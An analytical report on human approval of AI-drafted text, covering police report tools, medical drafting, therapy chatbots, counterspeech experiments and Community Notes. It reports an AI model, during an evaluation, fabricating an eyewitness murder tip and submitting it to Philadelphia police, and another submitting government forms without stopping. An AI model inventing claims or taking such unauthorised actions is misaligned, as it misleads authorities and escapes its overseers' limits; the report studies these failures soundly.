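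Raters in the study of Indian eye doctors answered questions about harm, but the study didn't include a tool that comments on the doctor's own text. Such a tool would have to point out what the doctors' very short answers had left out, not just improve their wording.

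## Features meant to make reviewers more attentive

A developer can keep the machine's draft and add a feature that makes careless approval harder, whereas asking the person to write first changes the whole job. Each feature addresses at least one reason reviewers miss errors, such as rare mistakes, fluent wording, omissions or lack of time. The table lists the features from strongest evidence to weakest.

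| Feature | Problem it targets | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Telling reviewers to look for errors, or showing them the original recording | Nothing to check the draft against | False details in a police report |
| Withholding advice until a clinician approves it | Advice going out on trust | Doctors' edits to notes and messages about simulated patients |
| Labelling the draft as machine-written | Too much trust in fluent text | Edits to scientific abstracts |
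| Asking for a judgement before showing the draft | The pull of the machine's answer | Essays and judgements about images |
| Matching reviewers to the subject | Lack of knowledge | Mostly ratings of medical images |
| Limiting workload | Time pressure | Estimates from tissue images |
| Highlighting or listing possible faults | Fluent wording and omissions | Mainly how well software finds errors by itself |
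| Blanks, deliberate errors and compulsory edits | Approval without reading | Use by police, with their effect on real errors still to be shown |

Only the first two rows involve false or dangerous statements in sensitive text, and even there the researchers didn't measure a detection rate.

### Labelling the draft

The easiest feature to add is a label marking the draft as written by AI, which is supposed to make the reviewer read it more critically. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 297 people with a background in computer science. Each edited three research paper abstracts. Some people received abstracts written by GPT-4o and others received the human-written originals, and about half of each group knew which they had. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work.

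| Average number of characters changed | Writer not told the source | Writer told the source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written abstract | 245.1 | 210.5 |
| Human-written abstract | 310.0 | 247.9 |

People edited the AI's text slightly less when it was labelled as such, though the difference could be chance. Among people willing to use AI themselves, the label clearly reduced editing. Reviewers accepted 77 per cent of the labelled AI abstracts after editing and 71 per cent of the unlabelled ones, a difference that could also be chance. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people who knew the source edited more carefully, but they measured the quality of abstracts and planted no harmful errors.

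In most drafting tools, reviewers learn nothing new from a label marking text as AI-written, because an operator who has just clicked a button to generate a reply knows that a machine wrote it. Labels are more useful to people who see the text later. In a study summarised by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, 92 senior police officers with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports tried to tell which reports colleagues had written with AI, and did no better than chance. Utah and California have passed bills requiring police to disclose the use of AI, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

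### Blanks and deliberate errors in police reports

Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon, transcribes the sound from an officer's body camera and has a language model turn it into a report. The officer edits the report and takes responsibility for it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes four features that are meant to make officers read the draft:

- Blanks. Where the recording lacks a necessary detail, the draft contains a marker telling the officer to insert it. A report that still contains a marker can't go through.
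- Deliberate errors. If the department turns this setting on, the software adds absurd sentences, such as one revealing that an international spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels. They appear only once the officer has accepted the draft for editing, and she has to remove them before she can submit it.
- Compulsory edits. A department can require officers to change 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words, or merely remind them to.
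- A signature. The officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail and is willing to testify to its accuracy.

Blanks are the most promising of these because they make an omission visible. A reply to the parent of the child with ketoacidosis might have contained a blank for the child's blood sugar, which would have pointed the physician towards diabetes. But the software can only leave a blank for information it detects is missing, and the draft about stomach viruses went wrong because the software never identified diabetes as a possibility. EFF also notes that officers can quickly delete the markers without adding anything.

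Deliberate errors give officers a reason to expect something wrong in every draft. But an officer can spot an absurd one, such as a mention of squirrels, while skimming, without comparing the draft with what she remembers. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* suggests that such errors may do little because they are so unlike the mistakes AI makes, but says that this needs testing. It also describes an equally absurd real mistake from Utah, where a film was playing in the background of a recording and the AI reportedly wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. That mistake is easy to catch, but if the film had been a crime film, the AI might have written that the suspect had a gun, which would be harder to notice.

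Experienced officers miss those more believable mistakes. The memo also describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which they corrected prewritten reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had never been trained to edit AI text, and nothing depended on the result, so officers at work might do better.

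The compulsory edits can reward the wrong behaviour. With a 10 per cent minimum, the software would reject the 20-word reply about surgeons if the operator changed only "Half" to "Many", but accept it if she changed five harmless words and left the false figure in. In Draft One, moving words around also counts as a change. A reviewer who receives a perfect draft still has to alter it, and may introduce a mistake.

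### Whether departments use the safeguards

Many police departments don't want the deliberate errors. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, found that two of four Colorado departments, Arvada and Westminster, had turned the feature off, while the other two, Frederick and Wheat Ridge, used it.

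Departments have also relaxed other limits. By default, officers can't use Draft One for felonies or incidents that lead to an arrest, but Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions". Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) covers an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, who found that some departments had also switched off tools that show which reports AI wrote. EFF obtained records in which Axon disclosed a bug that had let officers get around active safeguards at least three times.

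The department's reluctance is understandable. Officers may find it slow and insulting to delete nonsense from every report, and if a bug let a sentence about a squirrel through, it would embarrass everyone in court. But a department that turns the feature off needs another way to find out whether officers read their drafts. For a long time Draft One made this very difficult because it didn't keep the original draft, so nobody could compare it with the final report. An Axon manager explained that the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon has since added an option to keep the originals, but it is off by default.

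*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that records much more, logging typing, pasting and use of AI so that someone can later replay how a text was written. People who inspected the records liked them, but some of the writers felt uneasy about such detailed recording. A log also can't show whether a reviewer understood a draft, only how long she had it open.

In an outside study summarised by the ACLU, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them written by officers using Draft One. They saw no reliable difference in overall quality, but rated the AI-assisted reports significantly less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The senior officers had not been at the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate the reports seemed. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of blanks or deliberate errors.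 Stanley also cites a randomised trial in one department that found no saving in writing time.

### Deliberate errors as a test

Planted errors would be more informative if they resembled real ones. The Federation of American Scientists suggests inserting mistakes that AI is likely to make and recording which officers correct them. An officer who often misses them may need training, and if most officers often miss them, the department has a wider problem.

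The same method could measure the detection rate in any organisation, but it takes a lot of planted errors. If a reviewer catches six out of 20, her observed rate is 30 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 52 per cent. If she catches 30 out of 100, the range narrows to between 22 and 40 per cent. With one planted error in every 20 drafts, she would have to review 2,000 drafts to reach 100. An organisation could get a useful average for its whole staff much sooner.

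Planting realistic errors is also more dangerous than planting squirrels. The software has to keep a list of the errors and remove any the reviewer misses before the message goes out. If it misses one, the patient receives a mistake that the organisation created on purpose. Reviewers may also waste time looking up facts that the software has falsified, and a few might become so suspicious that they start changing correct statements.

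### Looking for errors and checking the original

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested two simpler safeguards on 432 people. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report about it that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details damaged their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

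Either actively watching for errors or viewing the body camera footage largely prevented this. The study is the closest thing here to a test on harmful errors in text. However, Spearing and colleagues measured what people remembered and believed, so the result doesn't show how many false details an officer would correct. Participants also knew the true story beforehand, like an officer who was at the scene but unlike a doctor reading about a patient for the first time.

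Telling reviewers to look for errors takes almost no time, but the effect may wear off after several hundred good drafts. Watching the footage takes far longer, so a department might do it only for serious cases or for a sample. Boulder's police tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Draft One shows the transcript beside the report. Checking the report against the transcript is quicker than checking it against the recording, but less reliable. If the software misheard "he had no knife" as "he had a knife", the transcript and the draft will contain the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it. According to Axon's guide, users with newly created roles can read transcripts by default but can't view the recordings. Unless an administrator changes this, those users can't check the recording for such mistakes.

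### Google's doctors in the approval seat

An organisation can also make approval a fixed stage that the software has no way to skip. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical system AMIE. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken. Each case had three steps:

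1. The system asked the patient about symptoms and medical history in a text chat. It was not allowed to offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a separate program checked every message and rewrote any that did.
2. It then wrote a structured note for a doctor, with the patient's account, the findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafted a message to the patient.
3. The doctor saw the note and the draft beside the full transcript and could edit both. She then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

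Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario took place three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career doctors, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow the same rules and write the same documents as g-AMIE. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the documents without knowing who had interviewed the patient. Independent doctors then rated both the original and the edited documents.

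| Who interviewed the patient | Gave no personal medical advice | Leading diagnosis correct | Message approved, with or without edits | Editing improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 71.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40 per cent less time than holding a full text consultation. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' work, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews, the reviewing doctors described reviewing as demanding.

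Their edits didn't improve the diagnoses or treatment plans by a statistically significant amount. For g-AMIE, the raters thought editing had made the diagnosis better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. This is some of the most direct evidence that e, the share of sound drafts that a reviewer spoils, isn't zero. But a lower rating doesn't mean that a patient would have been harmed. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may just have preferred the fuller version.

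The doctors seem to have been better at removing false statements. Vedadi and colleagues found that the doctors could consistently correct invented details and often added urgent tests or a higher level of care. These are the edits a safety check should produce, and an average rating may hide their value. But the raters thought that in most cases the doctors hadn't edited the notes appropriately.

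Every case in the study had an approval step, so the study can't show that the step made doctors more careful. It does suggest two useful design choices. Reviewers had the transcript, so they could check the note for errors, such as when g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. Patients also expected an answer later, so doctors didn't have to decide while someone waited in the chat, though this means patients with urgent problems wait too.

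### Highlighting doubtful statements and listing faults

A tool can mark the statements that most need checking, so that a fluent false sentence stands out. In the draft about surgeons, the operator would see "Half of our surgeons are Muslim" in yellow because the software had found no source for it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies this idea to summaries of witness testimony. It treats invented content as unavoidable and concentrates on showing the reader unsupported claims and omissions. One reason it gives is that Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools invented content more than 17 per cent of the time, even though the tools retrieved real documents.

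The danger is that an unmarked sentence looks as if someone has already checked it. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 30 per cent of errors. With highlighting, she catches 90 per cent of the errors the software marks, but relaxes and catches only 10 per cent of the rest. If the software marks 70 per cent of errors, her detection rate rises to 66 per cent:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If it marks only 20 per cent of them, the rate falls to 26 per cent, slightly worse than with no highlighting at all:

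0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Even good highlighting software can tire reviewers with false alarms. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain ten statements each, and 70 of the 10,000 statements are false. Software that marks 70 per cent of the false statements and 5 per cent of the true ones will highlight 49 errors and about 497 correct statements. After checking about ten correct statements for every error, many reviewers would start to ignore the highlights. Raising the threshold for highlighting reduces false alarms but leaves more errors unmarked.

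Highlighting can't mark what a draft leaves out. A second model can cover omissions by listing possible faults beside the draft, such as "does not mention diabetes" or "gives no source for the figure". Some models are already good at finding faults, but in Litvak's test on psychology papers, the errors that every system missed were all deletions. The list may therefore be least complete for omissions, where the reviewer needs it most.

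A feature that flags faults in a draft won't necessarily get the reviewer to correct them. A physician who sees nine trivial flags about style may not read the tenth, about diabetes. She may also accept a mistaken flag and make a good reply worse. The most useful test would repeat the experiment by Biro and colleagues with the same faulty drafts, give half of the physicians a list of possible faults, and count both the errors physicians corrected and the ones they introduced.

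### A judgement before the draft appears

A tool can hide its draft until the reviewer has answered a short question. A physician might have to type the most likely diagnosis and how soon the patient needs to be seen, and the software could then point out any conflict with the draft. The reviewer keeps most of the convenience of a machine draft.

The evidence for this comes from other tasks and is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' essay experiment, people who outlined first reasoned better than those who adopted the AI's text, but the groups' instructions also differed in other ways. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people who judged first still often deferred to a biased AI.

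Stanley proposes something similar for the police. Officers would record a spoken account from memory, and the software would only transcribe and tidy it. The original recording would remain as separate evidence. He argues that a report based on body camera footage merely repeats the footage and can change what the officer remembers.

Draft One now lets officers speak or type additional details before it generates a report, but they can skip this step. The software works the details into the draft but doesn't store the officer's original words, so a supervisor can't later compare the officer's first account with the report. A version that kept the account and showed any conflicts with the report would be a much better safeguard, although it would also create another document for defence lawyers to request.

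A short question adds a modest amount of time. Ten seconds per message adds nearly three hours to reviewing 1,000 messages. But reviewers in a hurry may type anything that unlocks the draft, and a reviewer who commits to a wrong diagnosis may defend it even when the AI is right.

### Fewer drafts and better-matched reviewers

None of these features helps a reviewer who has no time to act on what she sees. Suppose she takes 40 seconds to read a draft, and one draft in four contains a figure that takes three minutes to look up. She then averages 85 seconds per draft, or about 42 drafts an hour. If her manager expects 60, she can reach the target only by leaving figures unchecked. A limit of 40 drafts an hour would give her time to check the figures but wouldn't ensure that she does.

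In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, but they were judging images, so the result only indirectly supports a limit on drafts. The limit also creates a queue. If 60 messages arrive every hour and the operator can review 40, she ends an eight-hour shift 160 messages behind, and the people left waiting may be patients or targets of an attack.

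Organisations can also send each draft to someone who knows the subject. An operator who used to work in a hospital might know without looking it up that the figure about surgeons is wrong. Experience also helped the radiologists in the mammogram experiment resist wrong suggestions. Among the people who edited abstracts for Hazra and colleagues, those with doctorates changed the AI's text more than the human text, while less qualified people changed the human text more. This shows that the two groups treated AI writing differently, but not that those with doctorates caught more errors.

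Software can match reviewers to texts. Hazra and colleagues used a program to compare each finished abstract with the reviewers' own publications, then look for the best overall allocation in which every abstract had three reviewers. An NGO could do the same with the topics its operators know. The program would have to use the hateful message as well as the draft, because a draft that misunderstands the message may also lead to the wrong expert.

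Matching also has limits, because specialists are scarce and sending them every difficult draft lengthens their queue. Experience doesn't guarantee good edits either. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's work had supervised colleagues before, but they still worsened more of its diagnoses than they improved. They might have helped more by only checking its notes against the transcript.

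## Systems that send messages without individual approval

All of these features assume that somebody approves each message. Whether approval is worth the effort depends on what happens without it, and there is less evidence about this than one might expect. In some experiments that appear to test automatic replies, researchers checked the replies before anyone else saw them. Those experiments are still useful, mainly because they show which problems reviewers miss.

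### An invented witness in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's form to say that it might have information. The headline of Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account.

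The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic didn't tell the police about it until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police call the delay unacceptable and point out that the cases involve real victims and grieving families.

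Individual approval would almost certainly have stopped this message. Unlike the physicians who had to recognise ketoacidosis, a reviewer would have needed no special knowledge to reject it, because a program running a test can't have witnessed a murder. But she would have had to know that a program wrote the tip. An officer who saw only the completed form could not have ruled it out so easily.

Anthropic could have required approval, or it could have prevented the test software from submitting forms to real websites. The second option would have taken no reviewer time. Telling a model to stop may not be enough. Anderson mentions another case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action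 and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The company has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The case can't show how often such things happen, because nobody has published how many forms the model handled properly. It also happened during a test of the model's abilities, which nobody had chosen as a way to write to the police.

### Reading the messages afterwards

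Therabot, a chatbot for people with mental health problems, answers immediately, and in its first randomised trial staff read the messages later. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, who published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025, gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to Therabot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list.

Staff stepped in 28 times, about once for every four people using Therabot. In 15 cases they were worried about a participant's safety, for example after the person mentioned suicidal thoughts. In the other 13 they corrected something inappropriate the chatbot had written, such as medical advice.

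Approving each message would have mattered mainly in those 13 cases. Staff recognised the problems when they read the replies, so a reviewer who read them before they were sent could probably have stopped them. The 15 safety cases arose from what participants had written. Somebody had to notice that a participant was in danger and contact them, and even a perfect chatbot reply might not have been enough. A service could therefore let the software send its own replies and still need people to read the conversations.

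The number of bad replies may also be higher than the 13 that were corrected, because staff could count only the ones they noticed. People reading a long record of mostly good messages may become as inattentive as people approving each message before it is sent.

Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent among participants using Therabot. But the trial compared these participants with people on a waiting list, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse if a clinician had approved each reply. Approval would also have made them wait for answers in the middle of a conversation.

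How much harm a later check prevents depends on how many people have already read the message. Suppose an NGO lets software post public replies, and a supervisor finds half of the harmful ones and deletes them after six hours. If 60 per cent of a reply's eventual readers have seen it by then, her work prevents

0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent

of the readings of harmful replies. Approval before posting, with the same detection rate, would have prevented 50 per cent. In a private chat the only reader has usually seen the message within seconds, so a later check prevents almost nothing directly. It can still lead to a correction, and to a change in the software that stops the same mistake from reaching other people.

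### Human-written replies as a benchmark

For counterspeech, the most useful benchmark is a field experiment that Dominik Hangartner and colleagues published in 2021. It involved 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. A control group received no reply, and the rest received replies that people had written in advance. Some replies asked the user to empathise with the people under attack, some warned of consequences and others used humour.

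Only the appeals to empathy had consistent effects. They increased deletion of the original message by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the following four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Both effects are small by the convention for Hedges' g, but they are changes in users' behavior rather than their stated intentions.

Prewritten replies also need approval only once. If an organisation has five messages, a reviewer can spend an hour examining each one, and software can then send them thousands of times without risk of a new insult or invented figure. This doesn't fit neatly into the list of six divisions of labour, because a person has approved every text but not every use of it.

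### When tailored replies did worse

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, compared prewritten replies with replies that a language model had tailored to each hateful post. Their experiment on X, formerly Twitter, covered 2,664 users who had posted hateful messages in June and July 2024. They randomly assigned each user to one of five groups:

- no reply
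- a prewritten appeal to empathy
- a prewritten warning, along the lines of "This is hate speech! Such posts can damage your personal and professional reputation"
- an appeal to empathy that Llama 3 70B had written for that post
- a warning that Llama 3 70B had written for that post

The replies came from accounts with ordinary English names. The researchers had set up the accounts at least three months earlier and made them look natural with posts about things like sunsets. The researchers then followed each user for two weeks, looking at up to 100 posts.

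| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of the user's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Prewritten empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Prewritten warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The prewritten warning worked best. After adjusting for differences between users, Bär and colleagues found that it reduced hateful posts by about one per person compared with no reply. Users who received the tailored warning posted 0.84 more hateful messages than those who received the prewritten one. The tailored appeal to empathy made users less likely to delete their posts than if they had received no reply, and it led to more toxic language than the prewritten appeal.

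The evidence for each of these differences is modest. Four of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis have p-values below 0.05, all of them above 0.02. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the replies had no effect.) About one such result would be expected by luck among 18 comparisons. Some of the pattern is probably real, but the exact ranking of the replies could easily change in another experiment. Users who received tailored empathy also posted slightly fewer hateful messages than the control group, so tailored replies were not worse on every measure.

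Bär and colleagues manually checked that the posts really were hateful and that each reply had a suitable tone, avoided bias and was culturally sensitive, so the study did not test autonomous sending. The tailored replies did badly even with a person in the loop. More careful reading would probably not have helped, because a reviewer can't tell from a polite reply that its recipient will become more hostile over the next two weeks.

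She couldn't have relied on earlier research either. Empathy worked in 2021 and warnings did not, but in 2024 the results were reversed. Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform X had become more hostile since 2021. In their 2023 review, Chung and colleagues had already concluded that results depend heavily on the speaker, the target, the strategy and how researchers measure success.

### Why a reply can look better than it works

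One possible explanation is that people recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) found that both a classifier and human annotators could easily tell Llama 2's replies from human ones. The classifier scored 0.97, where 1 means no mistakes. Llama 2's replies were more polite and less specific. But models have changed a great deal since, and Bär and colleagues didn't ask recipients whether they had noticed that the replies were machine-written.

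Another possibility is that the replies weren't tailored enough. Llama 3 received the hateful post but not the conversation around it or the user's other posts. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, gave an older model, Llama 2 13B, that extra context and had it answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They called replies based on the toxic comment alone "generic", while Bär and colleagues had called such replies "contextualized", so the two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

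An extended version of the study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, reports ratings from 2,444 people who saw only the comment and the reply, and 2,353 who also saw the context. Each person rated replies from seven of the 36 set-ups. People who didn't see the context rated replies based on the conversation and the user's history as more adequate than generic ones and more likely to persuade the toxic commenter. Among those who did see it, only replies based on the conversation alone were rated significantly more likely than generic ones to persuade the commenter.

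The raters were guessing how someone else would react, as a reviewer does when approving a draft. Nobody sent the replies to the commenters, so the ratings are better evidence of what a reviewer would approve than of what would work. The raters also often disagreed about which replies were better.

The extended study gives a better idea of what a system might send without approval. The researchers retrained some versions of the model on Reddit conversations, on counterspeech or on both. In the worst of the seven set-ups, 13.3 per cent of the replies met the toxicity threshold that the researchers had used to select the original toxic comments. In another, 8.6 per cent were toxic and 90.6 per cent contained no recognisable attempt to moderate the conversation, such as an appeal to a norm or a request to behave differently.

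None of the nearly 4,800 raters saw a reply that met the toxicity threshold, because the researchers showed them only the 20 most typical replies from each set-up, and the toxic ones weren't typical. Rating typical replies is a reasonable way to compare average quality, but an organisation that used such ratings to decide whether a system could send replies without approval would miss the rare outputs that matter most.

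The three set-ups that used the model without retraining produced no toxic replies to the 128 comments. With a sample of that size, each set-up's true rate in regular use could still plausibly be as high as 2.3 per cent, or 23 toxic replies in every 1,000.

Automatic scores were no help in choosing among the seven set-ups. Their ranking had almost no relation to the ranking by people who saw only the comment and reply, and tended to be the reverse of the ranking by people who also saw the context. The set-up with 8.6 per cent toxic replies was among the best by the automatic scores. An organisation that drops human approval and relies on measures like these could choose one of the worst systems.

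### What the onlookers do

A reply to a hateful post can help other readers even if it doesn't influence the person who wrote the post. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these bystanders with Civilbot, a bot whose replies they had generated with GPT-5. The participants were 52 people in China aged 18 to 27 who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each read eight hateful posts and then Civilbot's replies on a copy of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. A label identified Civilbot as belonging to the platform.

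Participants gave the replies 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. Their confidence in answering hate speech and their willingness to take part rose slightly on average. Interviews showed that people reacted in four quite different ways:

- Some felt encouraged. One participant read a reply about prejudice against Koreans and thought of examples to use in an answer of their own.
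- Some felt that Civilbot had done the job for them, and preferred to "like" its reply.
- Some lost confidence. One reasoned that if an AI that knew more about the topic did so badly, they wouldn't know what to say either.
- Some joined in because the reply was poor. One person couldn't resist correcting it.

A platform that wants more people to speak up would welcome the first and last reactions, although it could hardly post bad replies on purpose. It is less clear whether the platform should worry about people who only press "like". They might never have written anything anyway, and several appreciated being able to show disapproval without a confrontation.

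Replies that used facts and reasoning scored better than those that appealed to emotion. Some participants thought it absurd for a bot to say that it stood with a group under attack. One said, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words." But none of the features that Wang and colleagues varied had a significant effect on willingness or confidence to respond, and the study did not compare the replies with human-written ones.

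Civilbot didn't test autonomous sending either, because two of the researchers had checked the replies beforehand and had the model rewrite any that didn't follow the intended strategy. Participants still found replies that misunderstood the post or attacked people for fairly mild opinions. A reviewer looking for those problems might have caught them, but the researchers were mainly checking whether the replies followed the strategy. It would have been much harder to predict that a weak argument would discourage one reader and provoke another into writing a better one.

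### Koko and the limits of a helper's approval

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the peer support service Koko, announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers could start from the model's draft when they answered someone in distress. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half.

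Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote, adding that simulated empathy felt empty. His posts caused an outcry because many readers took them to mean that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris responded that people had opted in. Koko didn't publish a full study, so it's hard to check how many recipients understood what they had agreed to, or how much their opinion of the messages changed.

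Koko had people supervising the messages, although people sometimes remember the episode as a chatbot counselling thousands of people by itself. The supervisors' approval could not settle whether the recipients had consented. A volunteer can judge that a draft is kind and send it in good faith, and the recipient can still feel deceived on learning that AI drafted it. Only the service can prevent this, by telling people clearly, before they ask for help, that AI may draft the replies.

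The Civilbot study suggests that telling people a message came from a bot doesn't always spoil it. Some participants trusted Civilbot more because it was a bot, and one said that people usually won't argue with a robot. But they wanted a fair judgement about somebody else's post, whereas Koko's users wanted somebody to care about them.

### Approval by people who usually disagree

In X's Community Notes system, volunteers propose notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. AI programs have also been able to write notes since a pilot began in July 2025, but they can't rate them. A note appears under the post for everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

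The software works out who usually disagrees from past ratings, without asking anybody about politics. In simplified form, it tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

Predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for people liking notes that suit their own side. The remaining score measures how helpful the note is across viewpoints, and X publishes the note if that score is above about 0.4.

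Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have −1, all are equally lenient, and the average is 0.2. Everyone in the larger group likes note A, and nobody in the smaller group does. Note B gets an average of 0.7 from both groups.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the larger group | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Rating from the smaller group | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 raters | 0.9 | 0.7 |
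| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

Note A would win an ordinary vote, but only note B appears. (The real software also pulls its estimates towards zero when there are few ratings, which makes it harder for a note to qualify on the strength of a handful of enthusiasts.)

No single person approves these notes, but they aren't sent autonomously, because most users can't see a note until enough people have supported it. This process is well suited to catching bias. A lone reviewer might approve a note that is insulting to one side if they agree with it, but raters from that side are unlikely to support it.

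The scheme is less good at catching mistakes that both sides believe. If raters of every viewpoint find "half of our surgeons are Muslim" plausible and nobody looks it up, a note making that claim passes. The same problem limits a second reviewer. In a 2025 paper about the scheme, Haiwen Li and colleagues, some of them at X, warned that AI programs might learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate.

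They also worried that machine-written notes could overwhelm the raters. If a note needs 50 ratings and each takes 30 seconds, raters spend 25 minutes on it, compared with the roughly 40 seconds an operator spent on a draft in the 2020 pipeline. If only one note in ten is published, that comes to more than four hours of rating per published note. X can manage this because many volunteers each do a little, but a charity with three operators can't. This kind of approval is also too slow for messages to a person in distress.

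### Which failures would a reviewer have caught?

Some of the texts in these cases were wrong in ways that someone who knew the situation could see by reading them. Others looked fine, and the problem was how people reacted to them or what the sender hadn't told those people.

| What went wrong | Did people approve the text first? | Would careful approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| A program claimed to know about a murder | No | Almost certainly |
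| Therabot gave medical advice or wrote something else inappropriate | No | Probably in most cases, since staff recognised the problem later |
| A retrained model wrote toxic replies | Nobody sent them | Yes, if the abuse was obvious |
| Civilbot misunderstood a post | Yes, but mainly to check the strategy | Probably, if the reviewer had compared the reply with the post |
| Tailored replies on X made some users more hostile | Yes | No |
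| Civilbot's weak arguments discouraged some bystanders | Yes | Sometimes, but the reaction was hard to predict |
| Koko's recipients disliked learning that AI had helped | Yes | No |

Approving messages one at a time does little to protect against a bad strategy. If tailored appeals to empathy make people angrier, a reviewer who approves 1,000 well-written ones adds to the harm with each approval. Her approval may also make matters worse by giving the organisation confidence in the whole campaign.

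An organisation can deal with this risk by trying the strategy on a small, randomly chosen group and measuring what people do next. This takes time and a large enough sample, since Bär and colleagues found only borderline differences with 2,664 users. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) proposes a quicker check, in which a model predicts how the hateful writer will react to a reply. The prediction could alert a reviewer to a bad reaction that she couldn't foresee from the draft. But such a model learns from past conversations, and the reversal between 2021 and 2024 suggests that its predictions could go out of date.

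Having a person approve each message is still useful for catching visible mistakes, even when the software has other safeguards. How much it helps depends on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, and many mistakes are much harder to spot than the false tip in Philadelphia.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have randomly assigned one model's messages to be sent with or without individual approval and compared the effects on recipients. The studies by Vedadi and colleagues and by Martone and colleagues come closest, but they had raters judge texts before and after editing and involved no real recipients.

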